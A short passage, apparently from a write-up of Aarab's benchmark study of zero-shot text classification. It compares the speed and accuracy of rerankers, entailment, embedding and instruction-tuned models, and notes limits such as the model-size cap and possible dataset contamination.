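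The models also differ in speed. Rerankers, like entailment models, must process each text once for every label. An embedding model can compute the label vectors once and then process each new text only once. In Aarab's measurements, embedding models generally offered the best balance of speed and accuracy.

Aarab limited the instruction-tuned models to 12 billion weights because the study was about fast, inexpensive classification. Their scores rose steeply between 3 and 8 billion weights, so the benchmark can't show whether the best reranker would also beat the much larger commercial models. The datasets are also public, and some models may have trained on them even if their developers didn't document it.
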